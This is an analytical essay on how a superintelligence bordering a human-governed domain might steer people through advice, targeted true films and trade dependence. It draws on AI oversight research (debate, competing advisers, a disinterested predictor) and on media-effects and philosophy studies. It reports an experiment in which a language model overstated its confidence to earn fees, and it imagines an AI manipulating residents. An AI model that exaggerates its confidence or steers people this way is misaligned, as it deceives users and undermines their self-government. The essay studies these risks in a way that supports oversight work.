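An adviser that didn't care what the residents did would have no reason to design a biased trial. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe how to train such a system. It would learn to estimate probabilities from a fixed collection of data, and its training would never reward it for what happens after people read its predictions. They prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if such predictors are rare to begin with and training does not happen to favor them. They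 give reasons to expect both conditions to hold but don't prove either, and the result does not cover people who misuse an honest predictor.

An indifferent predictor has no basis for choosing which of two accurate forecasts to publish. Bengio and colleagues leave that choice to a separate layer of code, using explicit criteria that people can audit. According to Heitzig, one suggested criterion is to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted probability of harm. For the bank, that would mean announcing 10 percent. This is surely the right announcement, but it still steers depositors, because the system chooses what to say according to what they will then do. Making the predictor indifferent only moves the steering into code that people can inspect.

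An adviser with no stake in the dam may still benefit from being consulted. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) tested how this affects honesty. In the game, a user can do a task herself or pay an AI to do it, and the AI keeps the fee even if it fails. The researchers told a language model its true chance of success on each task and asked it to report high or low confidence. It reported high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail.

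The same thing happened on real mathematics problems, where the model had to judge its own chances. Its average confidence was 9.6 percentage points higher than its accuracy outside the game, and the gap doubled to 19.2 points inside it. The researchers calculated that the model's exaggeration would deprive a trusting user of 68 percent of what she could have gained from an honest model. She couldn't have recovered 71 percent of that loss even if she had known exactly how the model exaggerated, because the reports no longer contained the information she needed.

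The researchers used a formula in place of a human user and gave the model a reason to exaggerate. The result doesn't show that a superintelligence would exaggerate without one. But a superintelligence that wants the domain's trust has such a reason, and it might tell the member of parliament that it is 95 percent sure about the dam when it is only 70 percent sure.

### Setting advisers against one another

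If one adviser can't be neutral, two opposed advisers might be enough. In "AI safety via debate", a 2018 proposal, two equally capable AIs argue for different answers and a human or a weaker AI decides who is right. A rival to the superintelligence would have had a strong reason to mention the dam that failed forty years ago.

Recent evidence is moderately encouraging for human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 507 people made judgments about little-known developments in science and technology. The researchers chose participants so that about half started with a mistaken view. Reading a short debate raised the share of correct judgments from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while a single AI arguing for one answer produced no improvement. In groups that combined their judgments by weighted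 voting, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

People who read a debate between AIs still chose the wrong one of two answers more than 40 percent of the time, when a coin toss would be wrong half the time, and those AIs were far from superintelligent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research by Engels and colleagues that compared debate with three other ways of overseeing a stronger AI. Debate did best for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the AI, but every method worked less well as the stronger system improved.

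Debaters also choose their words to win over the judge, so a debate has two advisers steering instead of one, in the hope that their influence mostly cancels out. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had AIs work together to find exactly where they disagreed and examine the evidence on that point. Non-expert AI judges were then right 62.1 percent of the time, compared with 49.2 percent after an ordinary debate. If that holds for people too, the people governing the domain would do better to ask their advisers for a joint account of their disagreement than to have them debate.

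Economic theory describes more precisely when competition between advisers protects the asker. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a doctor who consults several AIs, each of which wants good treatment for patients but also favors one company's drugs. Averaging the AIs' aims cancels out their biases and leaves the doctor's own aim. They prove that under this kind of condition, competing advisers can serve a user about as well as one that fully shares her goals. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the idea to advisers who speak privately to many users, and shows that competition can force them to reveal everything to win each user over.

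The proof's condition fails if one adviser always wants the border open and another always wants it shut, because no average of their aims depends on whether opening it would be good for the residents. The condition would hold for two advisers who both cared about the residents and leaned slightly in opposite directions. The domain also has only one superintelligent neighbor, and two copies of it would probably share the same leanings. If every available adviser wants the border open, competition between them will not produce a good argument for keeping it shut.

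The evenhanded AI that Schwitzgebel describes in *Humble Superintelligence* would also bring other superintelligences with different views into the conversation. Evenhandedness alone is not fully neutral. The residents start out 30 percent confident that opening the border would be good, and a perfectly balanced answer might leave them at 30 percent, so the border would stay shut. If the superintelligence knows that opening it would be good, the residents will have made the wrong decision because its answer was balanced.

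Including other superintelligences is the more promising part of his idea, because it makes it harder for an adviser to steer. Schwitzgebel argues that one superintelligence may be unable to predict another without carrying out all of the other's reasoning itself, which it could not do in time. An adviser that doesn't know what its rivals will say next can't be sure which answer will lead to the dam.

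### What the asker can do for herself

*Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions* lists precautions for people who talk to an AI that is somewhat more persuasive than any human. A weaker model could rephrase the AI's answers to remove any persuasive power that comes from their exact wording, and rephrase the questions so that the AI learns less about who is asking. People could stick to text, send no more than one message every four minutes and take an hour's break after each hour. They could also work in pairs, with one partner approving each message before the other sees it.

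These are sensible habits for the member of parliament. Rephrasing would remove much of the flattering language found in the *JANUS* experiment, and breaks would give her time to consult a human engineer. But none of them would help against the trial at the port, because rephrasing "the trial succeeded" doesn't change its meaning. It would also be hard to hide who is asking, because only one parliament is considering that dam.

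The list depends on persuasion working gradually and not spreading from person to person. Nobody has tested it against a highly persuasive AI. Its author suggests training a strong model to steer a weaker one that stands in for the human, but admits that the strong model might find tricks that work only on machines.

### Influence, steering and manipulation

The arguments support three claims to very different degrees: that every answer influences the asker, that every answer steers her, and that every answer manipulates her. It is easy to slide from one claim to the next.

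It is almost trivially true that answers influence the asker, because people ask questions so that the answers will change what they think or do. A superintelligence that promised to avoid all influence therefore couldn't answer any questions.

A far better-informed mind can answer some questions without steering the asker. If someone asks whether 91 is prime, the honest answer is no, whatever she plans to do with it, because 7 × 13 = 91. An AI may foresee exactly what she will do and still give that answer only because it is correct.

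The worry is stronger when a question has several honest answers, as political questions usually do. A superintelligence that chooses among them case by case, knowing what each would lead to, will find it hard to prove that the results didn't influence its choice. It could avoid steering by tossing a coin, but half the time it would then announce a 90 percent risk and ruin a sound bank. Nearly all the depositors would prefer it to steer, but they could reasonably object if it steered them toward an end they had not chosen or by a method they could not inspect.

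A fixed rule for answering helps limit steering, provided the superintelligence doesn't write it. An adviser that wanted a border opened could design a rule for that purpose and then never break it. Parliament could instead decide, before it has a particular question in mind, that it wants answers to include conditional forecasts, a stated level of confidence and the strongest evidence on the other side. The superintelligence would still have some choices about how to answer, and parliament might be tempted to ask it which rule is best.

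The claim that every answer manipulates has the least support. A conditional forecast that states its uncertainty and hides nothing important is not manipulation under any definition philosophers have proposed. Even the trial at the port is a doubtful case of manipulation. The residents know how it works, they reason perfectly and every report is true, so nothing bypasses their judgment or tricks them. Klenk might still call it manipulation, since the adviser chose the trial for its effect and not for how well it would inform anyone. On most other accounts, a superintelligence that had promised only not to manipulate could run the trial without breaking its promise, even though the trial would make the border open twice as often as it should.

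## Does showing people a better life interfere with their choices?

The residents who agreed to the trial at the port had at least asked for advice. Nobody in the domain asked for the film of life across the border, and nobody planned for a traveler to come home with a better battery and stories about where she got it. But the film and the stories can still make a nurse unhappy with twelve-hour shifts she never minded before, because she learns that nurses across the border work six hours.

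Only the film is meant to steer people, so a promise that forbids only steering would ban it and allow the stories. That would be a poor rule if accidental exposure changes people just as much. There is some evidence on this, because television and radio broadcasts have crossed several guarded borders, sometimes deliberately and sometimes by accident.

### West German television

Most East Germans could watch West German television, but people around Dresden and in the far northeast mostly could not, because they lived too far from the transmitters or behind hills. Researchers can therefore compare people who lived under the same government and differed mainly in what they could watch.

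*Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) uses a formerly secret survey of 3,564 East Germans, mostly teenagers and young adults, from the winter before the Berlin Wall fell. In the Dresden district, 64 percent never watched Western television, compared with 2 percent elsewhere. People who disliked the government may have been keener to watch, so the paper uses the difference in reception between districts, rather than a comparison of viewers with non-viewers, to estimate the effect on people who watched only because the signal reached them. It estimates that Western television made these people 11 to 15 percent more supportive of the communist government.

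People who could watch West German television were also less likely to try to leave. In the parts of the Dresden district without reception, 6.03 of every 1,000 residents applied for an exit visa each year, compared with 2.82 where people had full or partial reception. The comparison covers only 16 counties, but people could lose their jobs for applying, so an application is better evidence of discontent than a survey answer.

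The best explanation seems to be that television gave people an escape. Viewers were clearly more satisfied with how they could spend their free time. In the town of Weissenberg, where residents had illegally put up a satellite dish, local officials reported that everyone who had applied to leave had withdrawn their application. The officials were pleading to keep the dish, so they had a reason to exaggerate. Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern, in *How did West German TV affect East German protests*, also found no evidence that Western television played an important part in mobilizing the 1989 protests.

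Seeing a richer life therefore doesn't always make people want to move to where it is. But East Germans had no legal right to emigrate, so watching Western television may have been a substitute for leaving, whereas people in the domain can apply to leave. West German television was also full of ordinary entertainment, unlike the superintelligence's film.

Television still changed what East Germans wanted. *The causal effect of watching TV on material aspirations* (Hyll and Schneider, 2013) found that people who watched it tended to have higher material aspirations. *Exposure to Television and Individual Beliefs* (Hennighausen, 2012) found that it made people more inclined to think that success comes from effort rather than luck, and this effect seems to have lasted up to ten years after reunification.

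Advertising had an effect too, even though viewers could not buy most of the products when they saw them. Bursztyn and Cantoni, in *A Tear in the Iron Curtain*, studied the spending of 9,305 East German households in 1993, three years after reunification. Compared with households in areas without reception, those in areas with it spent 1.5 percent more on a type of product for each extra minute a day it had been advertised in the 1980s. Soap, toothpaste and similar products had been advertised for almost three minutes a day, which implies a difference of about 4.4 percent. Total spending was no higher, so the advertisements seem to have changed what people bought without making them buy more.

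By 1998 the difference had disappeared. The effect of the old advertisements may have worn off, or people around Dresden may have caught up, because everyone in the east had been able to watch Western television since 1990.

*Western TV and Crimes against Foreigners in East Germany* (Fieles-Ahmad and Kvasnicka, 2026) reports that West Germany placed transmitters near the border and in West Berlin so that its programs would reach the east. The advertisers were selling to West Germans. If West Germany hoped to weaken the communist government, the evidence suggests that its broadcasts strengthened it instead, while the advertisers changed the habits of people they weren't trying to reach. Fieles-Ahmad and Kvasnicka also found an effect that probably no one planned. In the early 1990s, counties with reception had about 1.9 fewer murders and arson attacks against foreigners per 100,000 residents,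 a large effect when the average was 1.7.

### Broadcasts meant for somebody else

A broadcast can also turn people against whoever made it. Serbia and Croatia fought a war in the early 1990s. Serbian public radio, which has an official mission to strengthen Serbian identity, still reaches some Croatian villages near the border. For *Cross-border Media and Nationalism* (2012), DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues took a portable receiver to 139 villages in the area and could hear the Serbian stations in 16. In Croatia's 2007 election, the vote for extreme nationalist parties was 2.3 percentage points higher in those 16 villages, a big increase on a base of about 7 percent. Graffiti insulting Serbs was also more common there. Hungarian radio, which few Croats understand, had no such effect.

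An experiment with 80 Croatian students supports the idea that the radio caused this. Each student listened to 15 minutes of news and music. Those who heard some Serbian public radio felt colder toward Serbs than those who heard only Croatian stations. Those who heard a more neutral Serbian station fell in between. The researchers think the nationalist tone caused most of the effect.

They doubt that Serbia meant to provoke Croats, because nearly all the listeners are Serbs in Serbia, and a broadcaster aiming at Croatia would have put its transmitters closer to the border. A rule against steering would therefore not count the broadcasts as interference. Yet a shift of 2.3 points is more than twice what would reverse the domain's referendum on self-government. If voters in the domain picked up a program in which people across the border joked about how backward the domain was, they might choose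 self-government by a landslide.

Once a superintelligence notices that a program is leaking and can predict the effect on the vote, it has to decide whether to let the leak continue. If it bases that decision on the result it wants, it is steering the vote, even though the leak began by accident.

Some exposure gives people new abilities as well as new wishes. Italian television reached part of communist Albania by accident. In La Fonte's *Foreign media, migration and language*, Damiano Argan and Anatole Cheysson compare neighboring places with and without the signal. In the 15 years after the government fell and people could emigrate, exposure raised the probability that a university graduate would leave by 26 percentage points. It had no effect on whether other people left. The main reason seems to be that viewers had learned Italian, which a doctor or lawyer needs more than a farm worker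 does. Learning a language gave the graduates more options, so it would be odd to say it interfered with their choices, but a small domain could still lose most of its doctors this way.

### Access and encouragement in Beijing

All these people found something on the air that they wanted to watch or hear. Access has much less effect when people have no particular interest in what it offers. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, followed 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave some of them free tools to get around China's internet censorship for 18 months. Nearly half of the students given the tools never used them, and almost none of the rest spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

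Some of the students also received small rewards for visiting Western news sites over four months. They went on reading after the rewards stopped, spending on average 435 percent more time on foreign news. When the free access ended, about 23 percent of these new readers paid to keep it. They had become more pessimistic about China's economy, more critical of its government and more likely to plan on graduate school abroad. When the researchers ranked students by their knowledge, beliefs and intentions together, the median student who had received both access and encouragement moved from the 47th to the 55th percentile.

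According to the American Economic Association, Yang advises opponents of censorship that "we need to tell people where to look". A superintelligence that followed this advice would risk interfering with people's choices. An open library across the border might change very little, but paying residents to spend an hour a week in it might change a lot, even if nobody told them what to conclude. The superintelligence could also foresee what they would conclude.

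The experiment also complicates the idea that people should be left with the preferences they already have. The students showed little interest in foreign news before the rewards, but a few months of reading it led many of them to value it, so their preference was less settled than it might have looked. Chen and Yang think the students had underestimated the worth of foreign news because they had so little experience of it.

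### Judges who have lived both lives

Suppose two residents of the domain see life across the border. Ruth, the nurse, applies to leave, and a year later says she would never go back. Oskar, a baker, stays to look after his parents. He was content last year but now finds the bakery dull and the town small. We can ask whether each person's new preference is really their own, and whether it deserves more weight than the old one.

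In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed that one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all the people who have experienced both decidedly prefer it, and not because they feel morally obliged to. Mill was comparing kinds of pleasure, but we can extend his test to ways of life. Ruth's preference counts under this test because she has lived on both sides. Oskar has only seen pictures of the other side, so his preference doesn't count yet, but neither did his belief last year that the bakery was all he wanted.

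Oskar's discontent doesn't prove harm by Mill's standard, since he could now be both unhappier and better informed. Mill thought it better to be a dissatisfied human being than a satisfied pig, because the pig knows only its own side of the question.

The test has two weaknesses here. First, the people who emigrate are self-selected. If 1,000 of 100,000 viewers emigrate and 900 are glad they did, we learn about the 1% who most wanted to go, but little about Oskar. Second, living somewhere changes the person judging it. Mill himself thought people can lose their taste for higher pleasures by neglecting them. After ten years in a place where a superintelligence runs everything, Ruth might find the arguments of a town meeting merely tedious. Her neighbors at home could say she has lost a taste they still have, and she could say they have never known anything better.

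In *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2014) doubts that anyone in Ruth's position can weigh the two lives in advance. Some experiences teach you something you could only learn by having them, and also change what you care about. In Paul's best-known example, you have one chance to become a vampire. All your friends who have done it say that it is wonderful and that you can't understand until you try. Their testimony doesn't settle the matter, because they now have a vampire's tastes. Similarly, the film can show Ruth a six-hour shift, but not what it is like to be the person she would become.

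Paul suggests choosing instead by whether you want to discover what the new life, and the new self, would be like. Ruth can reasonably leave for that reason. If she leaves because the film convinced her that she would be happier, her reason is shakier, even if she does turn out to be happier. This may understate how much she can know, since a friend who had moved and come back could tell her a good deal. But the film shows no one who returned, and the superintelligence has a motive to leave such people out.

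Oskar has a different complaint, which is that nobody asked him whether he wanted to find out. He can't go back to not knowing, so the display has imposed a small transformation on someone who has chosen to stay.

### Contentment and sour grapes

Oskar's contentment last year may not show what he really wants, or that he was better off then. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) describes "adaptive preferences", which are wants that shrink to fit what is available, through a process the person doesn't notice or control. In the fable, for example, a fox decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training yourself to want less, as a Stoic might.

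If Ruth was content with twelve-hour shifts only because she had never heard of anything else, her contentment is weak evidence that long shifts suited her. Likewise, if a parliament shut out all news of the other side to protect its people's values, it might be protecting values they hold only because they can't compare their lives with any others.

Western television may even have helped East Germans put up with their own lives by giving them a few hours' escape into Western life each night. A superintelligence that wanted to keep the domain quiet could broadcast soap operas to it, and an exit poll would then show that people were happy with self-government.

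But a preference formed after seeing a better life can be distorted too. Elster also describes people who want something partly because they can't have it. Oskar can't leave while his parents need him, and that may be why the other side looks so good to him. If he were free to go, he might lose interest.

Ruth may be adapting too, in a more troubling way. Across the border, humans no longer make the collective decisions. If she says after a year that she doesn't miss voting, she may have learned that politics never mattered much to her. Or she may have stopped wanting a say because she can no longer have one. So we shouldn't automatically trust her contentment there, any more than her contentment at home.

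Elster offers some help in telling learning from adaptation. A preference that follows your circumstances should reverse when they do, whereas something you learned usually stays with you. If Ruth came home for six months and soon preferred the domain again, her tastes would seem to depend on where she lived. If she still preferred six-hour shifts and still didn't care about voting, she would seem to have learned something about herself. The Beijing students who kept reading without rewards, and then paid for access, look more like people who had learned something.

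The natural-shifts baseline can show whether the superintelligence changed someone, but not whether the unchanged person would have had better preferences, since a particular set of options would have shaped those preferences too.

### The history of a wish

We can also judge a preference by how the person came to have it. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), the philosopher John Christman proposed roughly that a desire is your own if you did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted if you had paid attention to it. You must also be able to reflect on how the desire developed without deceiving yourself, and that process must not have damaged your ability to reflect.

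The test can give different results for the film and the traveler's stories even when both produce the same desire. If Ruth heard about the six-hour shifts from a neighbor, she would have little to resist. If she learned that the superintelligence had tried many versions of a film and kept the one that got the most people to leave, she might feel used. She might also not mind, since the shifts really are six hours long. In that case, on Christman's account, her wish to leave would be her own.

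Oskar might dislike his discontent and wish he had never looked, but the discontent could still pass the test if he doesn't object to how it arose. He may think that seeing the truth about his neighbors was a fair way to become unhappy.

The difficulty is that Ruth reflects after the film has changed her, as Bob does with the conspiracy theories. Christman's condition that reflection be undamaged is supposed to exclude such cases. It works well for drugs or hypnosis, but it is harder to apply to a film that leaves Ruth as thoughtful as before and changes only what she thinks about.

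Alfred Mele, in *Autonomous Agents* (1995), uses a story about two philosophers to argue that whether a person's values are her own depends partly on how she acquired them. Ann works extremely hard because, over the years, she has come to value it. Beth is just as able but more relaxed, until their dean hires brainwashers who secretly give her Ann's values overnight. The two women now have the same priorities and approve of them equally, yet only Ann's are her own. Mele thinks this is because the brainwashing bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her own mental life and left her with values she can't simply shed.

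Neither Ruth nor Oskar is much like Beth. Both watched with their judgment intact, and both could have ignored what they saw, as most of their neighbors did. Under Mele's account, the film therefore seems as clearly acceptable as the stories. A gas that made people want to emigrate would not be acceptable, but most promises not to interfere would rule that out even without Mele's account.

In a 2023 series of essays on what she calls the value change problem, the AI safety researcher Nora Ammann argues that whether a change in someone's values is legitimate depends more on how it happens than on the values they end up with. She considers a change more legitimate the more the person can direct it. She warns that AI systems could cause illegitimate changes and could also prevent legitimate ones.

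The first danger raises practical questions about Ruth. Could she visit for a month before deciding? Could she come back, and would her job still be there? If so, she can correct a mistake, and her change of mind is easier to accept. The same film is much more worrying if people can leave but not return.

Ammann's approach also supports Oskar in a way that Mele's does not. A man listening to a traveler's story can ask for more or change the subject, but when he can see a screen from his kitchen, he can only control how much he watches by closing the curtains. This lack of control is a reasonable complaint even if every scene is true, and it is a stronger one for parents whose children have never known the view without the screen.

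The second danger is that a superintelligence could be too careful. If it hid every sign of prosperity to avoid disturbing anyone, it would keep people like Ruth from a change they might have directed well themselves.

### A different true film for every viewer

So far everyone has seen the same film. A superintelligence could show each viewer a different one. Suppose it has 100 true scenes and each film uses five of them. There are

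(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 75,287,520

possible selections, even if the order makes no difference. Ruth sees nurses going home at noon. Oskar sees an old couple whose son visits every day because he no longer has to get up at three to bake. Neither film contains a false picture.

Serbian radio changed the votes of perhaps 3 or 4 percent of its Croatian listeners, and nobody could have said in advance which ones. A superintelligence that could predict each viewer's reaction would know before the film began who would leave. That changes how much we can rely on each test.

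The superintelligence could easily pass Mill's test by recruiting only people who would be glad afterward. Nearly every emigrant would then report that the new life was better. That would be good for the emigrants, but although their reports would be persuasive, those who stayed could learn almost nothing from them about whether they should go too.

The superintelligence could get around Christman's test in the same way. If it can predict how Ruth will react to the film, it can probably also predict how she will react to learning how it chose the scenes. It could then pick a film that would make her leave and whose scenes were chosen in a way she wouldn't mind. She would sincerely accept how her wish to leave came about, but the superintelligence would have arranged that acceptance too.

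Mele's later argument in *Free Will and Luck* (2006) is closer to this case than the story of Beth. He imagines a goddess in a universe where everything follows from earlier causes. She creates a human embryo so that the man it becomes will perform a certain act thirty years later. The man grows up normally and thinks it over before he acts. If he isn't free, it is hard to say why anyone else in that universe would be, since his deliberation works just like theirs. Mele presents this as a challenge to people who think free will is compatible with such a universe, but he doesn't settle whether it is.

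Ruth's case is similar. If her decision would be her own after a chance conversation with a traveler, it is hard to deny that it would also be her own after watching a true film that leads her through the same thoughts. Her reasoning is the same even if somebody foresaw it.

But whether Ruth's wish is her own is a separate question from whether the superintelligence kept its promise. A promise of non-interference restricts what the superintelligence does, so it could break that promise by producing a wish that is authentically hers. The same is true of the wishes of the 6,001 voters who could decide the referendum.

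We exposed the AI behind the $250 gift by asking what it would have done if you had been different. The same question distinguishes the personal film from the leak. If Ruth had loved music and hadn't minded long shifts, the traveler's stories would not have moved her, but the superintelligence would have shown her concerts, and she would still have left. Her character therefore affects whether she leaves in the case of the leak, but in the case of the film it may affect only which scenes she sees.

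This suggests that if the superintelligence shows people anything, it should show everyone the same thing and should not choose it for its effect on viewers. For example, it could point a camera at a randomly chosen street and leave it running. Some viewers would still leave the human-governed domain, and others would stay and be unhappy, but no one would have chosen the view to cause either result. However, the superintelligence also runs everything on its side of the border, including the streets. If it built them for the viewers rather than for the residents, the camera would still steer people.

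## When does trade become interference?

Years of trade can leave the domain unable to stop buying, even if the buyers were right to make every purchase. Trade can look like the safest form of contact because a sale needs a willing buyer, whereas a film can appear on a screen without anyone in the domain agreeing to it. If a farmer swaps grain for a machine part, both sides presumably prefer what they get to what they give up.

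### Trading with a partner that is better at everything

Trade can help the weaker side even if its partner does everything better. Suppose these are the costs of grain and machine parts:

| | A tonne of grain | A machine part | Grain given up to make a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| The domain | 20 hours of work | 200 hours of work | 10 tonnes |
| The superintelligence | 1 minute of machine time | 2 minutes of machine time | 2 tonnes |

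If one part trades for five tonnes of grain, the domain gets the part for 100 hours of work instead of 200, and the superintelligence gets the grain for two minutes of machine time instead of five. Economists call this comparative advantage, where each side gains by producing what it is relatively good at making and trading for the rest.

Any price between two and ten tonnes benefits both sides. Restrepo (2025) points out in *We Won't be Missed* that a large enough trading partner makes both goods itself, so its own costs set the price. Here that price would be two tonnes, so the domain would get a part for 40 hours of work and keep the whole gain from trade. This assumes competition, however. If the superintelligence were the only seller, it could charge nine tonnes, and the domain would still be slightly better off buying.

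The argument holds only if the two sides' relative costs differ, the superintelligence gains at least as much from trade as it loses by dealing with slow human traders, and it is unable or unwilling to take what it wants. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Yudkowsky's point that the theory does not imply Europeans would profit more from trading with Native Americans than from taking their land. The promise of non-interference rules out such conquest.

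Even when the conditions hold, the theory implies only that people do better than they would without trade. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) argues that AIs able to do all human work could multiply until land and energy became scarce, and a person's wages might then be too low to buy enough food. He put the chance of this happening within 20 years at about one in three. The people of the domain have some protection because they can go back to feeding themselves, but they would lose it if they sold their land to the superintelligence or forgot how to farm.

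### The cost of stopping

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that voluntary trade creates power. A country would lose its gains from trade if the trade stopped, so a partner that can stop it has influence over that country. The influence is greater if the country would need a long time to adjust, or if people there depend on the trade for their livelihoods and will lobby to protect it. By 1938 Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria bought only about 1 percent of Germany's.

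Governments seem to understand this. Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, find that countries adjust their trade to build up more of this power when relations worsen and they expect disputes.

On Hirschman's account, a generous price can make the problem worse. If the superintelligence sells parts for two tonnes of grain, the domain receives all the gain from it, so only the domain would suffer if the trade ended.

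Now suppose the superintelligence starts selling food. The domain's 30,000 farm workers feed all one million people. Buying the food takes a hundredth as much labor as growing it, so 300 people making furniture for export can pay for all of it. A tenth of the original farms close each year. The domain stores six months' food, and reopening the farms would take two years, because people would have to clear fields, breed animals and learn the work.

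| Years of trade | Share of food imported | If imports stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing would change |
| 2 | 20% | The store would fill the gap for 30 months, long enough to reopen the farms |
| 5 | 50% | The store would fill the gap for 12 months, and people would then have half their usual food for a year |
| 10 | 100% | The store would last 6 months, and people would then have no food for 18 months |

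The domain can no longer safely stop trading once it imports more than a quarter of its food, because its food store can cover a gap of that size for exactly two years. It reaches that point halfway through the third year, when three-quarters of the farms are still open and few people are likely to be worried. After ten years, the superintelligence could raise its price fiftyfold. Food would still take only half as much labor as it once did, but parliament could no longer refuse to pay.

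None of this requires anyone to be foolish. Each shopper saves money on imported bread, and no single shopper closes a farm.

Hirschman later came to think his early work had neglected the ways a dependent country can escape. In his 1978 essay *Beyond asymmetry*, he suggested that a small country may work harder to escape than its large partner works to prevent it, because the partner is busy elsewhere. This is less encouraging for the domain, since a superintelligence could easily pay attention to everything at once.

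### Is an offer too good to refuse coercive?

Suppose that in the tenth year the superintelligence announces that it will sell food only if parliament opens the border to everyone. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed in 1969 that a threat would make someone worse off than in "the normal or natural or expected course of events", while an offer would not. The announcement is a threat, because by then refusing would lead to famine. Before the first sale it would have been an offer, because people who refused would have kept eating their own food.

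Nozick gives the example of a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 and one day demands an unpleasant favor as well. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman 1981) explains that this counts as a threat even if the dealer should never have sold the drug, because the baseline is the usual sale, which the addict prefers to no sale. A good cause doesn't remove the coercion. Zimmerman borrows the case of a donor who has supported a college for years and threatens to stop unless it admits more women. The donor owes the college nothing and may be right about the women, but still coerces it. By this reasoning, the superintelligence would interfere if it made food supplies depend on how parliament votes, even though the Nicaragua ruling generally lets a state stop trading when it likes.

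The original sale is harder to judge. *Payment for research participation* (Wertheimer and Miller 2008) argues that offering people money to join medical studies is never coercive, though it may be an undue inducement, which usually means an offer so attractive that people stop weighing the risks sensibly. The cheap food might qualify if its price kept parliament from thinking about year ten. It wouldn't qualify merely because nearly everyone accepted it, since by that standard a well-paid job would be an undue inducement too.

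Zimmerman thinks an offer can be coercive, but only if the person making it prevents the recipient from having something better. In one of his examples, a factory owner kidnaps a man, leaves him on an island and offers him a terrible job there. That offer is coercive, but if a rival on the island finds the man first and offers him an equally bad job, the rival exploits him without coercing him. Zimmerman is also inclined to say that someone coerces a sick man if they quietly buy up all the penicillin and charge him an outrageous price, but not if they just happen to own the last of it.

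A superintelligence that sells food cheaply because it grows food cheaply is not preventing anyone from farming. If it set the price to drive the farms out of business, it would be more like the man who bought up the penicillin. Shoppers would see the same price either way, so the domain would have to find out what the superintelligence would have charged if the farms could have survived.

The philosopher Joan McGregor cares less about how the dependence arose. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her view, a stronger party coerces a weaker one when the weaker depends on the stronger to avoid a serious harm and the stronger takes advantage of its bargaining power. This seems the better test for year ten, when people would be just as hungry whether or not anyone had planned the dependence.

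These cases raise two questions that Millum and Garnett separate in *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive*. The first is whether an agreement is valid, and an offer rarely makes it invalid. The second is whether someone has had to serve another person's purposes because every alternative was unacceptable. A starving man who accepts food in return for degrading work may have agreed validly and be better off overall, but he has still lost some freedom. He would not have lost it in this way if the other person had only wanted him to eat, because the two would have shared that aim. The domain's dependence on imported food would therefore be less objectionable if the superintelligence wanted only to feed people, but the domain would have to take its word for that.

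A defender of trade can reply that refusing imports would leave people poorer and no freer. Without them, feeding everyone would take 30,000 workers instead of 300, and parliament would have to stop shoppers from buying what they want. The superintelligence could already overpower the domain, so the ability to cut off food would add little to its power.

The reply is right about what people would lose by refusing, and a ban on trade would restrict them. But unless the promise not to use force also covers trade, the superintelligence could exploit people's dependence and get its way by stopping the food, without breaking its word.

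### Losing influence without a hostile act

Trade could weaken self-government even if the superintelligence never stopped a shipment or made a demand. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI takes over that work, governments and companies can ignore people with less harm to themselves. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue, which often respond less to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them.

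Suppose the domain taxes imports from the superintelligence, and the tax grows to supply 80 percent of parliament's revenue. Parliament then has less reason to care whether its citizens are skilled and productive, and a strong reason to keep the superintelligence selling. Without being asked, ministers might drop any policy that could disturb the trade.

Kulveit and colleagues predict that people will stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which makes them need the AI sooner. Remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If parliament used the import tax to pay former farmers an allowance, they would not be poor, but they would depend on the government, which would depend on the imports.

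*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes between people losing relative influence, which can happen while they grow richer, and losing so much influence that they can't meet basic needs. Several replies address only the second. Restrepo calculates that average wages would end up higher than they were before AI could do all human work, although labor's share of total income would fall toward zero. Barnett notes that people whose wages were too low to live on could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* adds that a superintelligence would have no use for people and so no motive to exploit them the way farmers exploit animals. If it cared about them even slightly, it could look after them with a small fraction of its resources. These are good reasons to doubt that people would starve, but people living on an allowance have little say over whether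 it continues.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that technological progress will continue uninterrupted. That may be a fair objection to a forecast, but it doesn't help people whose domain already borders a superintelligence.

Kulveit and colleagues mostly describe AI replacing people inside a society's own institutions, which a border can help prevent. The domain could import food and machine parts and still have human judges, police and tax officials, whose cooperation parliament would need. This protection would weaken if ministries also imported decisions, for instance by buying software that drafted the laws.

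### Terms that limit dependence

How much the domain comes to depend on the superintelligence also depends on the form of the exchange. Suppose the superintelligence has developed a crop that yields ten times as much food. It could share the benefits in four ways:

| Form | What the domain receives | If the superintelligence stops |
|---|---|---|
| Gift | Free food every year | The domain has no food, no farmers and no export industry built to pay for food |
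| Sale | Cheap food every year | The domain has no food or farmers, but its furniture makers could pay another supplier, if there is one |
| License | Seed that local farmers may plant, renewed each year | Farmers lose the new crop but keep their land and skills |
| Fixed public good | Published instructions for breeding the seed, which anyone may use forever | There is nothing to stop |

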